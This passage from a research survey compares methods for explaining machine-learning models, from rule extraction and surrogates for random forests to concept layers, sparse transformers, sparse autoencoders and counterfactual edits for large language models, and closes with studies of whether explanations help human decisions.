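where ε is the loss in performance that one is willing to accept. If the best tree is wrong in 10% of cases and ε is one percentage point, the set contains every tree that is wrong in at most 11%. *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (2026) sets the tolerance as a fraction of the best loss instead, so a tolerance of 5% would admit trees that are wrong in up to 10.5%.

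Small changes in the data can therefore reshape a tree. Suppose a first split on debts misclassifies 100 of a lender's 1,000 past applicants, and a first split on income misclassifies 101. Adding two applicants could make income the better first split. Every later split would then divide different groups of people, so the new tree could look completely different but be just as accurate. *Is Model Instability just Noise to be Tolerated* (2026) notes that the Rashomon set of sparse trees can be exponentially large, and treats such changes in structure as something to measure rather than fix. The extracted rule lists that varied so much between folds have a similar problem, since most of them come from trees.

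Explanations from additive models vary too. In *Navigating the Rashomon Effect*, Rosenberger, Schröppel and colleagues (2025) trained 92 versions of an explainable boosting machine to predict bicycle rentals, all with comparable accuracy. Some left out wind speed, some forced its curve to only rise or only fall, and others allowed the curve up to 256 steps. A manager who wanted to know how wind affects rentals would get a different answer from each kind, although each answer would correctly describe its own model.

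Retraining a neural network with different random choices can change the explanation for a decision even when the decision and the data stay the same. In *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026) trained pools of 100 networks that differed only in their initial weights, the order of the data or the neurons randomly switched off during training. Changing the initial weights often produced fewer near-best networks than the other two changes did, but higher ambiguity, which is the share of inputs on which at least two of the near-best networks disagree. On tabular data, it also generally produced the least agreement about which features were most important, even when the networks made the same prediction.

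A lender could exploit this by choosing the accurate model whose explanation looks best. Fokkema and colleagues note that people can also deliberately make post-hoc explanations misleading.

In *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, Rudin (2025) uses the Rashomon effect to support her earlier argument that an accurate model can often be readable too. The argument applies mainly to noisy problems, such as predicting who will repay a loan, where even the best model makes many errors and good models are hard to tell apart. It applies less to recognising objects in photographs, where the correct answer is rarely in doubt.

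Researchers can now list all the good sparse trees for some datasets, not just one. With such a list, a lender could look for an accurate tree that ignores postcodes, or check whether income appears in every good tree. A feature that appears in only a few of them is weak evidence about why people default, even if those trees are easy to read. Rudin recommends studying causes with methods that don't depend on any single model.

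## What happens when the methods are compared on the same data?

Running several methods on the same models and data avoids the mismatched tests behind published rating tables. In *Interpreting Random Forests*, Mairhöfer, Krause and colleagues (2026) did this for 12 methods of explaining random forests. They trained forests of 500 decision trees on 67 public datasets, 28 for regression and 39 for classification. They also ran 11 simulations in which they knew which features affected the outcome.

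### How the methods summarise a forest

Four of the methods matter most for the results:

- SLIM divides the inputs with a small tree and fits a separate linear model to the forest's predictions in each leaf. For a lender, it might produce one formula for applicants who earn less than £40,000 and another for everyone else.
- inTrees collects rules from the forest's own trees. It removes redundant conditions, then repeatedly picks the rule with the lowest error on the cases that no earlier rule covers. The result is a rule list.
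- SIRUS grows a second forest to imitate the first and keeps the rules that recur in many of its trees. It allows only certain thresholds for numerical features, so that the same rule can recur. Its prediction is a weighted sum of the rules' outputs.
- ART, short for artificial representative tree, builds one new tree. At each step it adds the split that makes the tree most similar to the trees in the forest, for instance in the features they use.

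The most representative tree (MRT), an older method related to ART, selects the tree in the forest that is closest on average to all the others. Two of the study's four authors helped develop ART, and five of the 11 simulations come from the paper that introduced it.

The study classes SIRUS and two similar methods, RuleFit and node harvest, as rule extraction. But as used in this study, all three learn only from the forest's predictions, so they are also surrogates. Of the four rule methods, only inTrees takes its rules from the forest itself. It chooses them by their errors on the real outcomes, so it isn't directly optimized to match the forest's predictions.

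### A different winner for each goal

The table shows which methods ranked best on the 67 public datasets.

| Goal | Regression | Classification |
|---|---|---|
| Predictions closest to the forest's | SLIM | inTrees |
| Features closest to those the forest uses | MRT, then SIRUS | MRT, then inTrees |
| Fewest splits or conditions | ART | ART, with CTree close |
| Best predictions of the real outcome | SLIM | inTrees |
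| Shortest running time | A single ordinary tree | A single ordinary tree |

No method came first on every goal. inTrees led for classification, but it and RuleFit gave the least accurate predictions for regression.

In regression, SLIM's predictions were the closest to the forest's on 23 of the 28 datasets. An ordinary linear model was among the best three on 14 datasets but beat SLIM on only three. Mairhöfer and colleagues still recommend the linear model when it does about as well as SLIM, because one set of weights is easier to interpret than a different set for each group.

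SLIM looks simple partly because of how the study measured complexity. For trees, it counted only splits. With 20 features, a SLIM tree with three splits has four leaves and up to 4 × 21 = 84 coefficients, but its complexity score is 3. A plain linear model gets one point for every coefficient. This scoring also gives SLIM an advantage on the study's combined measure of error and complexity.

The size limits were uneven too. Most trees had to keep at least 10% of the training cases in each leaf, which allows at most nine splits. RuleFit was similarly limited to about nine conditions and linear terms in total. *Interpretable Random Forests via Rule Extraction* (2020), which introduced SIRUS for regression, reports that RuleFit and node harvest typically produce 30 to 50 rules. Node harvest's rules can overlap, so the leaf limit did not cap their number, and in one simulation it used a median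 of 103 conditions. RuleFit's poor regression results therefore come from a heavily shortened version, while node harvest used much longer models to get its good results in the simulations.

ART's models were short by any of these standards, with three or four splits in the regression simulations and two to five in the classification simulations. MRT's models were at the other extreme because MRT takes a whole tree from the forest. In one simulation, that tree had 671 splits.

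The main results are ranks, which don't show how large the differences were. A method that wins narrowly on most datasets and loses badly on the rest can still have the best average rank. Every method ran with default or recommended settings, so tuning could change the order.

### The same predictions from different features

Mairhöfer and colleagues measured two kinds of similarity between an explanation and a forest. Prediction similarity is how closely their outputs agree, which for classification is the same as fidelity. Structural similarity is how much they use the same features. For each tree in the forest, the researchers counted the features used by the tree or the explanation but not both, divided by the total number of features, and then averaged over all the trees.

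Suppose there are 20 features, a tree in the forest uses features 1, 2, 5 and 9, and a surrogate uses 1 and 7. They differ on features 2, 5, 7 and 9, so the distance is 4/20 = 0.2.

The two kinds of similarity diverged in one of the simulations. Each case had 20 yes-or-no features, but the outcome depended only on the first two, through the XOR pattern, and the forest was trained on 100 examples. RuleFit's predictions were closer to the forest's than any other method's, but its structural similarity was low. Anyone who used its rules to explain the forest would have been misled about which features the forest used.

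MRT had the highest structural similarity in this simulation and gave the best account of which features the forest used, but it used most of the 18 irrelevant features as well as the two relevant ones. ART and inTrees used only the two relevant features and gave the best account of what caused the outcome.

The better choice depends on the reader's purpose. A scientist studying the outcome would want irrelevant features left out, but an auditor checking whether a lender's forest uses postcodes would want to see them even if they didn't improve its accuracy. A compact summary might leave the postcodes out.

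In the simulations with linear effects, linear models were among the best at reproducing the forest's predictions, but their structural similarity was low. In two other regression simulations, MRT had the highest structural similarity but the lowest prediction similarity.

Structural similarity is a coarse measure because it ignores thresholds and the direction of each effect. Two models that use income would count as identical even if higher income helped the applicant in one and hurt them in the other. In a simulation with only two features, ten of the methods had a distance of zero, so the measure could not distinguish between them.

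### Timeouts, crashes and missing results

Most of the methods took seconds. On the regression datasets, ART, RuleFit and SLIM were the slowest, with medians of about one minute for ART and RuleFit and 0.85 minutes for SLIM. These times are approximate because the computers in the cluster differed.

Some runs took far longer than the medians. The team stopped any run after 24 hours, and ART reached this limit every time on two datasets. If those runs are counted as 24 hours each, ART's average over the 28 regression datasets is at least 2 × 1,440 / 28 = 103 minutes, while its median is one minute.

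The number of columns seems to matter as well as the number of rows. ART finished on shopping records with 166,821 rows and 10 columns, but not on insurance claims with 187,027 rows and 127 columns. RuleFit finished on the insurance data but timed out on the two largest datasets, which have more than 540,000 rows each.

Node harvest produced results for only 13 of the 28 regression datasets, mostly because its software crashed. Some of the failures were on very small datasets, including one with 167 rows, so they are weak evidence of how the method scales. The study used the programming language R, whose official package archive had already withdrawn the node harvest package in 2022 and withdrew those for inTrees and SIRUS in January 2026. A user who picks one of these three methods may have to maintain old code.

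Missing results affect the rankings in several ways:

- Node harvest was among the best three on seven datasets. That is more than half of the 13 it completed, but only a quarter of all 28.
- Because node harvest completed only 13 datasets, at least ten of SLIM's 23 wins came without it as a competitor. Those wins might have been the same anyway, but the study can't show this.
- SLIM also failed on some parts of four datasets. On one, a set of 97 prostate cancer cases, it failed in seven of the ten rounds of cross-validation, so its result comes from the other three.
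- Only six of the 12 methods could take part in classification, because the software for the others did not support it or handled too few of the datasets. inTrees therefore came first among six methods and a reference tree.

Mairhöfer and colleagues leave failures out of their rankings, which suits readers who want to know how good the explanations are when a method runs. Ranking failed methods last would better suit users who need software that always works. The study reports each failure and its cause, so readers can recalculate the rankings either way.

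### Earlier timings

Older benchmarks are more informative about how long each explanation takes. Bodria, Giannotti and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking and survey of explanation methods for black box models*, tested local surrogates and rule methods on the Adult census and German credit datasets. For an XGBoost model on Adult, LIME took about 0.1 seconds per explanation, SHAP 0.2, Anchors 5 and LORE 50. These figures are only orders of magnitude, but the methods that produce rules (Anchors and LORE) were much slower than those that produce feature scores (LIME and SHAP).

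On the Adult dataset, SHAP took between 0.001 seconds for logistic regression and 3 seconds for CatBoost, another boosted-tree program. The benchmark used a different version of SHAP for each type of model, so the range reflects both how hard each model is to explain and which algorithm was used.

Cesarini, Malandri and colleagues (2024) measured how explanation time grows with the number of features in *Explainable AI for Text Classification*. They trained a linear classifier to separate positive from negative film reviews and varied how many of the most common words the explanations covered. The table gives the times in seconds. BRCG, one of the methods listed, learns a very short set of rules.

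| Method | 10 words | 100 words | 1,000 words | 10,000 words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME, one review | 1.06 | 1.07 | 1.08 | 1.14 |
| SHAP, one review | 0.02 | 0.21 | 40.18 | Out of memory |
| Logistic regression surrogate, whole model | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.44 | 1.30 |
| Decision tree surrogate, whole model | 0.06 | 0.23 | 0.78 | 1.47 |
| BRCG, whole model | 0.10 | 2.25 | 72.3 | Too slow |

SHAP was about 50 times as fast as LIME with 10 words but took nearly 40 times as long with 1,000, so a benchmark at only one of these sizes would have been misleading about which is faster. Methods in the same family also scaled differently. The decision tree scaled well, but the other rule method did not.

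### Do feature scores have higher fidelity than rules?

Cesarini and colleagues conclude that feature-based explanations have higher fidelity than rule-based ones. With 10,000 words, the logistic regression surrogate agreed with the classifier on 99% of reviews and the decision tree on 76%. BRCG reached at most 63% at the sizes it could handle, compared with about 50% for random rules.

This test strongly favoured logistic regression, because the classifier was itself linear and therefore easy for another linear model to imitate. The regression could also use up to 10,000 weights, while the tree had 20 rules with roughly 170 conditions in total. The team explained only the linear classifier because it was the most accurate of the three models they had trained. A tree might have been much better at imitating either of the other two, a random forest and a boosted-tree model.

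The conclusion also covers fewer methods than it appears to. The study gives fidelity figures for only two feature-based methods, the simple classifiers logistic regression and naive Bayes, and none for LIME or SHAP.

Bodria and colleagues did compare local methods, and their results don't favour feature scores in general. The table shows fidelity averaged over 50 cases.

| Data and model | LIME | SHAP | Anchors | LORE |
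|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, logistic regression | 0.979 | 0.613 | 0.989 | 0.984 |
| Adult, XGBoost | 0.977 | 0.877 | 0.978 | 0.982 |
| German credit, XGBoost | 0.999 | 0.821 | 0.802 | 0.982 |
| German credit, CatBoost | 0.979 | 0.670 | 0.620 | 0.981 |

LORE's rules did about as well as LIME. Anchors matched them on Adult but not on the credit data.

SHAP's low scores are probably misleading. SHAP doesn't produce a surrogate that can classify new cases, so the researchers trained a classifier on the sum of each case's SHAP values and measured how well it agreed with the model. But SHAP values and their baseline add up to the model's output, so the right threshold on the sum should reproduce every decision. Logistic regression is one of the easiest models to explain, so its score of 0.613 probably reflects a problem with this workaround rather than with SHAP.

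### When an empty explanation scores well

Even among rule extraction methods, fidelity is hard to interpret without knowing the number and length of the rules. *A Quantitative Evaluation of Global, Rule-Based Explanations of Post-Hoc, Model Agnostic Methods* (Vilone and Longo, 2021) compared five ways of extracting rules from small neural networks on 15 datasets. C4.5Rule-PANE had the highest fidelity on all 15. On Adult, its 1,152 rules agreed with the network in 97.9% of cases, while TREPAN's nine rules agreed in 90.0%. On a forest cover dataset, C4.5Rule-PANE reached 77.0% agreement with 150,534 rules averaging 21 conditions each, while TREPAN reached 44.8% with nine rules.

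Vilone and Longo scored each method on eight measures and used the Friedman test, which compares average ranks, to look for an overall winner. They found a difference significant at the 5% level on only one of the 15 datasets. With 15 tests, chance alone would produce 0.75 such results on average.

This doesn't show that the methods are about equally good, because the test combines conflicting measures, such as fidelity and the number of rules, so a method's strengths and weaknesses tend to cancel out. The test for all the datasets together is also unreliable, because it gives a Friedman statistic of −1,414, and this statistic cannot be negative.

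A result on a chess dataset shows why combining the measures is risky. The method REFNE found no acceptable rules, so its fidelity was zero. It still got the best possible score on four of the eight measures, because it had the fewest rules, the shortest rules, no overlap between rules, and answers that never changed when the inputs changed slightly.

### The families that are missing

None of these four comparisons includes scores for a counterfactual method. Cesarini and colleagues exclude counterfactuals because researchers evaluate them with different methods and measures. Bodria and colleagues describe several counterfactual methods, including DiCE, but don't test them on tabular data.

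Researchers usually compare counterfactual methods only with one another. In *CEL*, for example, Furman, Lenkiewicz and colleagues (2026) tested 14 of them on 18 datasets, using the usual criteria, such as validity and closeness. Stefanowski adds the criterion of whether the counterfactual lies in a region where most cases belong to the desired class. There is no obvious way to score SLIM and inTrees on any of these criteria, because they don't propose a changed input.

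Shared measures can be unreliable even for comparing methods within one family. *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?* (2026) cites a benchmark of feature attribution methods in which common measures of faithfulness were only weakly related and could rank the same methods in contradictory orders.

Interpretable architectures are nearly as scarce. The only one in the random forest study is its reference model, a single decision tree trained on the real outcomes. The study also trained the same kind of tree on the forest's predictions, which allows one direct comparison. In two simulations of reading digits from a faulty display, each tree predicted the real digits better in one simulation, so training on the forest's predictions had no consistent advantage.

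A single small tree is a weak representative of interpretable architectures, though. The study doesn't include an explainable boosting machine, so it doesn't show whether it is better to explain a forest with SLIM or replace the forest with a readable model. Accuracy on new data would be a fair measure for that comparison, since both models can make predictions.

Comparing counterfactuals with rules and surrogates would need a shared task, such as finding a change that alters the decision. LORE already returns rules that suggest such changes. For one person whom the model predicted to earn more than $50,000, a capital loss of at least $436 would reverse the prediction, according to LORE's rule. Bodria and colleagues print this rule but do not score such rules separately. Checking the rule for that person would take one model call. One could test the changes suggested by a surrogate tree or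 a rule list in the same way, and compare their success rate and distance with those of DiCE.

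## Which families work on large language models?

Most models in the comparisons so far were forests or small neural networks. A large language model has billions of parameters, and its output at each step is one of roughly 100,000 tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Versions of all four families run on such models. But a method can return an explanation for every input and still account for little of what the model does, so the share of behaviour it captures matters as much as the size of model it can handle.

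Nearly all language models are transformers, which process text in layers. In each layer, an attention step moves information between positions in the text, and a feed-forward step then processes each position separately. The result at each position is a list of numbers called the hidden state. The model turns the last hidden state into a score, called a logit, for every possible next token, and uses these scores to choose one.

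### A concept layer in a model with 8 billion parameters

Steerling-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters, is an interpretable architecture. Its developer, Guide Labs, sells interpretable models. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, describe how they placed a version of a concept bottleneck between the last hidden state and the logits. The layer splits the hidden state *h* into three parts:

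*h* = *k* + *u* + ε

Here *k* is a weighted sum of 33,732 named concepts, *u* is a weighted sum of 101,196 concepts that the model learned without labels, and ε is the remainder. Because the final step is linear, each token's logit is exactly the sum of the contributions from *k*, *u* and ε. For example, a token's logit is 6 if the named concepts contribute 2, the unlabelled concepts contribute 5 and the remainder contributes −1. In the finished model, at most 32 named and 128 unlabelled concepts are active at each position, so a reader can list every active concept.

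The named concepts needed labelled text, and people could not have labelled enough of it. The training data contains about 11 billion short passages. At three seconds per label, checking them all for a single concept would take one person more than 1,000 years. The team automated the work in three steps:

1. A language model, Mistral Small, tagged 44 million passages, producing about 14 million different tags.
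2. The team grouped similar tags, discarded incoherent groups, had Mistral name the rest and merged near-duplicates.
3. A smaller model learned to assign the resulting concepts and labelled 1.5 trillion tokens of text.

The last step, labelling the text, added only about 2.4% to the computation used to train Steerling. At two operations per parameter per token, a labelling model with 0.6 billion parameters needs about 1.8 × 10²¹ operations for 1.5 trillion tokens, while training took 7.6 × 10²². The main training run used 320 graphics processors for three weeks. The concept layer accounts for about 4% of the finished model's parameters.

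The labels are usable but noisy, because the names suit the word lists well but some of the lists have no clear meaning. When people saw only the words most associated with a concept, they rated the words as forming a recognisable concept in 55% of responses and as incoherent in 17%. In a blind comparison covering 34 concepts, people rated the automatic names 3.98 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.50 for names written by other people.

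### How much of Steerling the concepts explain

Madsen and colleagues measure the concept layer's share of a prediction as

(|*k* part| + |*u* part|) / (|*k* part| + |*u* part| + |ε part|),

where each part is its contribution to the logit. The average was 0.876 before the model learned to follow instructions and 0.893 afterwards. This counts the unlabelled concepts as explained. In the example with contributions of 2, 5 and −1, the score is 7/8, or 0.875, although the named concepts supply only 2/8.

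Removing the remainder, ε, would give a perfect score. When the team tried this on a smaller model, its accuracy at choosing sensible endings for short passages fell from about 36% to 31%, where guessing would give 25%, so they kept ε. The survey *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (Gao, Meng and colleagues, 2026) describes side channels like this one as trading some structural fidelity for capability.

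The decomposition also starts late in the computation. It shows that a concept such as "contract law" raised a token's logit, but not why the transformer activated that concept. Madsen and colleagues say they don't claim the whole model is understandable. A concept can also leak other information. Their measure of the overlap between named and unlabelled concepts, where lower is better, rose from 1.546 to 2.863 when the model was trained to follow instructions.

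The developers chose these metrics, and one of them is scored by a model that helped make the labels. Mistral Small tagged the text and named the concepts, then rated how well the tokens that each concept promotes match the concept's name, with an average of 3.77 out of 5. Tests by an outside team with its own judge and questions would provide stronger evidence.

Changing a concept and watching the output is a more direct test. The developers amplified 72 randomly chosen concepts, and a judge scored how strongly each appeared in the text and how well the text read, both from 0 to 2. In the model after its main training run, amplifying concepts made them appear more strongly than describing them in the prompt did (1.07 against 0.91), but the writing was much worse (0.97 against 1.59). About a third of the concepts never activated, however strongly the team amplified them. Further training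 that included amplified concepts raised the two scores to 1.25 and 1.06. The combined score was then 1.148, almost the same as the 1.156 for ordinary prompting on the earlier version. Amplifying concepts does affect the output, but it had no clear advantage over a written instruction for controlling the model.

### Does the penalty stay fixed as models grow?

Madsen and colleagues conclude that the concept layer imposes a small, fixed penalty that does not grow with scale. To test this, they trained ordinary language models, diffusion models, and versions of both with the concept layer. A diffusion language model, such as Steerling, learns to fill in hidden tokens instead of always predicting the next one. For each of several computing budgets, the team trained models of different sizes and found the size with the lowest prediction error, or loss. They then fitted

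lowest loss = *a* × *C*^α,

where *C* is the amount of computation and a more negative α means faster improvement.

For diffusion models, α was −0.053 without the concept layer and −0.072 with it, so ten times as much computation reduces the loss by about 11% without the layer and 15% with it. The team attributes the steeper curve to the list of concepts, which is the same length in every model. The concept layer therefore makes up about 89% of the parameters in the smallest model, which puts that model at a disadvantage that shrinks as models grow. If the measured trends instead continued at larger sizes, the interpretable models would eventually overtake the others.

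This supports the claim that the penalty did not grow over the range tested. The paper describes that range as three orders of magnitude of computation, but the budgets it lists run from 6 × 10¹⁸ to 3.1 × 10²⁰ operations, a factor of only about 50. Steerling used about 250 times the largest of these budgets. Its loss was 2.72, fairly close to the 2.61 that the team's best curve predicted from the small models. A simpler straight-line fit predicted 2.25. But the forecast was for a model with a concept layer, so its accuracy doesn't show how an 8-billion-parameter model without one would have performed.

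The full-size comparison is with other developers' models. The table shows average benchmark scores before and after training to follow instructions, with a different set of tests for each column.

| Model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 51.6 | 33.6 |
| Llama 2 7B | 48.2 | 27.9 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 49.3 | 37.4 |
| Llama 3 8B | 60.0 | 55.4 |
| Gemma 1 7B | 60.4 | not reported |
| LLaDA 8B | 61.8 | 54.7 |
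| OLMo 2 7B | 67.3 | 51.7 |

Before instruction training, Steerling's score is about 11% below the average of the other six, which matches the developers' figure of roughly 10%. All six used 2 to 16 times as much computation, so if more training would have closed part of the gap, interpretability accounts for only some of it. The developers also hid too many tokens late in training and included too little mathematics and code. These mistakes had little to do with concepts, and the developers only partly corrected them afterwards.

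After instruction training, the gap to the average of the other five models is about 26%. Those five are also several generations behind the best models of late 2026. Steerling shows that a concept layer can run in a capable model of this size, but nobody has yet shown how much performance a frontier model would lose by using one.

### Making most of the weights zero

Another kind of interpretable architecture is a transformer with far fewer internal connections. In an ordinary transformer, almost every neuron connects to every neuron in the next step, and one weight can serve many unrelated purposes. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), a paper from OpenAI, describes models trained with most of their weights forced to zero, which makes the remaining connections easier to trace.

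The researchers find out how a model performs a task by removing as much of the model as they can while it still succeeds. They call what is left a circuit. One task is to close quoted text in computer code with the same type of quotation mark that opened it. A person can check the sparse model's complete procedure for this task. One neuron detects that a quotation mark is present, and another detects whether it is single or double. A later attention step uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and the second to copy its type.

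Across the paper's tasks, circuits in the sparse models were on average about 16 times smaller than those in dense models with a similar loss. Removing only the circuit severely damaged performance, which is good evidence that the model relies on it. Concept layers offer nothing equivalent, because they don't explain the computation below them.

*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) tests whether individual weights have their own explanations, and finds that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in sparse transformers do. This was not true of Pythia-70m, a small dense model.

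The OpenAI team estimates that sparse models take 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and use as equally capable dense models. Graphics processors are built to multiply full tables of numbers, so scattered zeros save them little work, and a sparse model needs to be much wider to match a dense one. If Steerling's 161,000 processor-hours grew 100-fold, its three-week run would take almost six years on the same machines.

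The models are therefore small, and the tasks are simple. To partly get around this limit, the team trained sparse models alongside an existing dense one, with "bridges" that translate between their hidden states. Researchers could then study a behaviour in the sparse model and test the finding in the dense one. But the explanation would again be a surrogate, so they would have to measure its fidelity to the dense model.

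Gao, Meng and colleagues survey many other interpretable architectures, and the same limit recurs. For instance, codebook features force each hidden state to be a combination of entries from a learned list, but researchers have tested them only on relatively small language models.

### Surrogates for the inside of a model

LIME and KernelSHAP can explain a language model's answer by removing words and running the model again. The most ambitious surrogates imitate its internal steps instead. The basic tool is the sparse autoencoder, a small network trained to rewrite a hidden state as a short sum of recurring patterns, called features. Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting Rule-Based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers*, give the formula as

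*x* = Σ *f*ⱼ(*x*) *d*ⱼ + error,

where *x* is the hidden state, *d*ⱼ is the direction that represents feature *j*, and *f*ⱼ(*x*) is how active that feature is. Training penalises both the error and the number of active features. People or language models then work out what each feature means from the texts that activate it most.

The formula looks like Steerling's, but the features come from an already trained model and are not named in advance. The original model does not use them, so a poor fit would not affect its answers.

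These dictionaries can be larger than the model they describe. Friedman and colleagues used one with 24,576 features for each layer of GPT-2 small, a 2019 model with 124 million parameters. Each feature needs one list of 768 numbers to detect it and another to write it back, which comes to about 38 million parameters per layer and 450 million for all 12.

Sparse autoencoders can run on very large models. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) trained one with 16 million features on GPT-4. When they substituted its output for the original hidden state, GPT-4's loss rose to that of a model trained with about a tenth of the computation. By that measure, the features miss much of what makes a large model better than a smaller one, though many are easy to understand.

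The features may also depend on the random seed used in training. Madsen and colleagues cite work in which autoencoders trained with different seeds found different features, and random baselines did as well as trained autoencoders on some common tests. They are promoting a rival approach, but null tests like those described earlier would address their criticism directly.

A transcoder imitates a feed-forward step by taking the hidden state before the step and predicting what the step will add to it. If researchers replace every feed-forward step with transcoders, they get a replacement model in which they can trace how features in one layer activate features in the next.

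In *Circuit Tracing* (2025), Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic used a version in which each feature can write to its own layer and all later ones. This shortens the chains of features but requires more parameters. A model with 18 layers needs 18 + 17 + … + 1 = 171 sets of output weights instead of 18. If each layer has the same number of features, the total number of parameters, including those that read the hidden states, is about five times as large.

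Their largest replacement model for an 18-layer research model produced the same next token as the original in about half of the cases tested. This fidelity is low compared with that of the surrogate trees discussed earlier, but matching one token out of many thousands is much harder than matching a choice between "approve" and "refuse".

To explain a particular prompt, the researchers add the error back at every step. The result matches the original exactly, but only because it includes this unexplained part. They also keep the attention pattern fixed, so the explanation shows what information moved between words but not why the model attended to those words. When the same group applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model, they reported satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

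Much of this work assumes that single neurons are too hard to interpret, because one neuron can respond to several unrelated things. When a neuron can be interpreted, it has a clear advantage over a feature from a dictionary, because it is part of the original computation and describing it introduces no reconstruction error.

Even so, knowing each neuron's main function would not be enough to explain a model's answer. A single answer can involve thousands of neurons, and the explanation would also have to show how they combine.

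### Rules for attention

Rule extraction has made less progress on language models. NeuroLogic's rules for DistilBERT, described earlier, covered only one narrow task. Friedman and colleagues tried a more general approach in GPT-2 small, looking for rules that predict when each feature in an attention step's output will be active.

The basic rule is a skip-gram, in which a feature activates when one pattern appears earlier in the text and another appears at the current position. For example, one feature follows the rule "If … then". The method turns a pair of patterns into a rule if two scores are both positive. The attention score measures how strongly the current pattern attends to the earlier one, and the value score measures how much the earlier pattern then promotes the feature.

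With 24,576 input features, each output feature has about 600 million possible pairs. The team first kept the 100 earlier features with the highest value scores, then the 100 best current features for each. They ranked the remaining 10,000 pairs by their effect on a small set of examples.

About 100 skip-gram rules were enough to describe most features well. Each of the model's 144 attention heads (the units that carry out attention) had a dictionary of 2,048 output features. At 100 rules per feature, a full description could need up to 29 million rules, which would take more than nine years to read nonstop at ten seconds each. That description would still leave out the feed-forward steps. Rules for later layers were also less accurate and needed more terms, and their conditions refer to other features instead of words.

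Short rules failed in two ways. First, some features depend on something being absent. For example, one feature activates at the end of web addresses, following the rule ":// … com", but not if the address contains "twitter". This happens because tokens share a fixed total of attention. If "://" normally receives 60% of the attention and "twitter" takes half of that, only 30% is left to promote the feature. Friedman and colleagues found possible distractors of this kind for many features even in the first layer, and more often in later layers. For first-layer features, adding the distracting word to real examples lowered the activation.

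Other features depend on counting. One became more active the more often the word "games" appeared. A skip-gram cannot express this because it only records whether a pattern is present.

The test probably makes the rules look better than they are. It compared the texts that activated a feature most strongly with random texts that did not activate it. Random texts rarely contain near misses, such as a Twitter address, so the test would seldom catch a rule that applies too broadly.

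### Changing the text

A counterfactual for a language model is an edited text that changes the model's answer. If a model labels the review "The plot was thin but I loved it" as positive, replacing "loved" with "endured" might make the label negative. As with other counterfactuals, checking the result takes one model call, whatever the model's size.

Finding the smallest edit is the difficult part. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are about 5 million ways to replace one token in a 50-token text. Checking them all with an 8-billion-parameter model would take about 4 × 10¹⁸ operations, or at least three and a half hours on one of the processors that trained Steerling. There are about 12 trillion ways to replace two tokens, and checking those would take the same processor around 1,000 years. Most of the edited texts would also be nonsense.

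Practical methods therefore search only a small part of this space. Ross, Marasović and Peters (2021), in *Explaining NLP Models via Minimal Contrastive Editing (MiCE)*, used a classifier's gradients to find the words that most influenced its decision. They hid those words, had a second language model fill the gaps with text suited to the desired answer, and searched for the smallest share of words they could hide and still change the decision. The edits were fluent and usually changed the decision, but they weren't guaranteed to be the smallest possible. The second model also needs training for the task, and the classifiers were far smaller than current language models.

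Counterfactuals work better for classification than for open-ended writing. If a model writes a 500-word answer, almost any edit to the prompt will change some of the words. Someone must decide which differences count, such as a different recommendation or a refusal, and often needs another model to detect them. The explanation then also depends on how accurately that model detects them.

A user can also ask a language model what would have changed its answer. This takes one extra request and no search, so it needs far less computation than the other methods here. But the model generates the reply the same way it generates any other text, and nothing in ordinary training ensures that the reply reflects how the model reached its first answer.

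Madsen, Chandar and Reddy (2024) tested whether language models' explanations of their own answers are faithful in *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?* They asked a model to edit a text so that its own answer would change, then gave it the edited text in a new conversation so that it couldn't simply repeat the answer the edit was meant to produce. Results depended on the model and the task. When the task was to judge whether reviews were positive, counterfactuals were the most faithful kind of self-explanation for Llama 2, but not for Mistral or Falcon.

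Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, also checked whether the edits were small. Models usually gave counterfactuals that altered the answer but changed far more than necessary. When asked for the smallest possible change, they usually made one too small to alter the answer.

In the toy loan example, the first kind of reply would tell the refused applicant to earn £100,000 and clear both debts. The second would suggest an income of £50,000 with the same two debts, which scores −0.3, so the lender would refuse again. A user could catch the second error by submitting the new application, but would need a proper search to find that £56,000 was enough.

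## Do explanations help people understand or decide?

Researchers can measure running time, fidelity and stability without showing anyone an explanation. To measure usability they need participants, and their experiments cover four different outcomes:

- satisfaction, or whether people like an explanation and feel that they understand the model
- prediction, or whether they can work out what the model will do with a new case
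- decision quality, or whether they get more decisions right
- appropriate reliance, or whether they follow the model when it is right and overrule it when it is wrong

An explanation can help people make more correct decisions overall while making them worse at catching the model's errors. Suppose a model gives correct advice on 80 of 100 loan applications, and a loan officer follows 70% of the correct advice and 70% of the incorrect advice. The officer gets 56 decisions right by following correct advice and 6 by overruling incorrect advice, for a total of 62. Now suppose an explanation makes all the advice more persuasive, and both rates rise to 90%. The total rises to 74 (72 + 2), but the officer catches only two of the model's 20 errors instead of six.

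### How much explanations add to advice

*How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) pooled 33 studies from 27 articles, all of which measured the accuracy of yes-or-no decisions, such as whether a borrower would repay a loan. It reports effects in standard deviations, calculated by dividing the difference between two groups' average accuracy by how much accuracy varies between individuals.

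Most of the benefit of AI advice with an explanation seems to come from the advice rather than the explanation. People who received both did better than people without any help by 0.52 standard deviations (4,589 participants), but better than people who received the advice alone by only 0.09 standard deviations (7,706 participants). If individual accuracy has a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, these are gains of about 8 and 1.4 points.

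The table breaks down the comparison with advice alone.

| Studies | Effect | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.09 | 0.01 to 0.16 |
| Low risk of bias | 0.05 | −0.04 to 0.14 |
| Some concerns | 0.11 | −0.04 to 0.25 |
| High risk of bias | 0.28 | 0.11 to 0.45 |
| Feature attributions | 0.11 | 0.02 to 0.19 |
| Similar examples | 0.07 | −0.14 to 0.27 |
| Counterfactuals and anchors | −0.02 | −0.26 to 0.21 |

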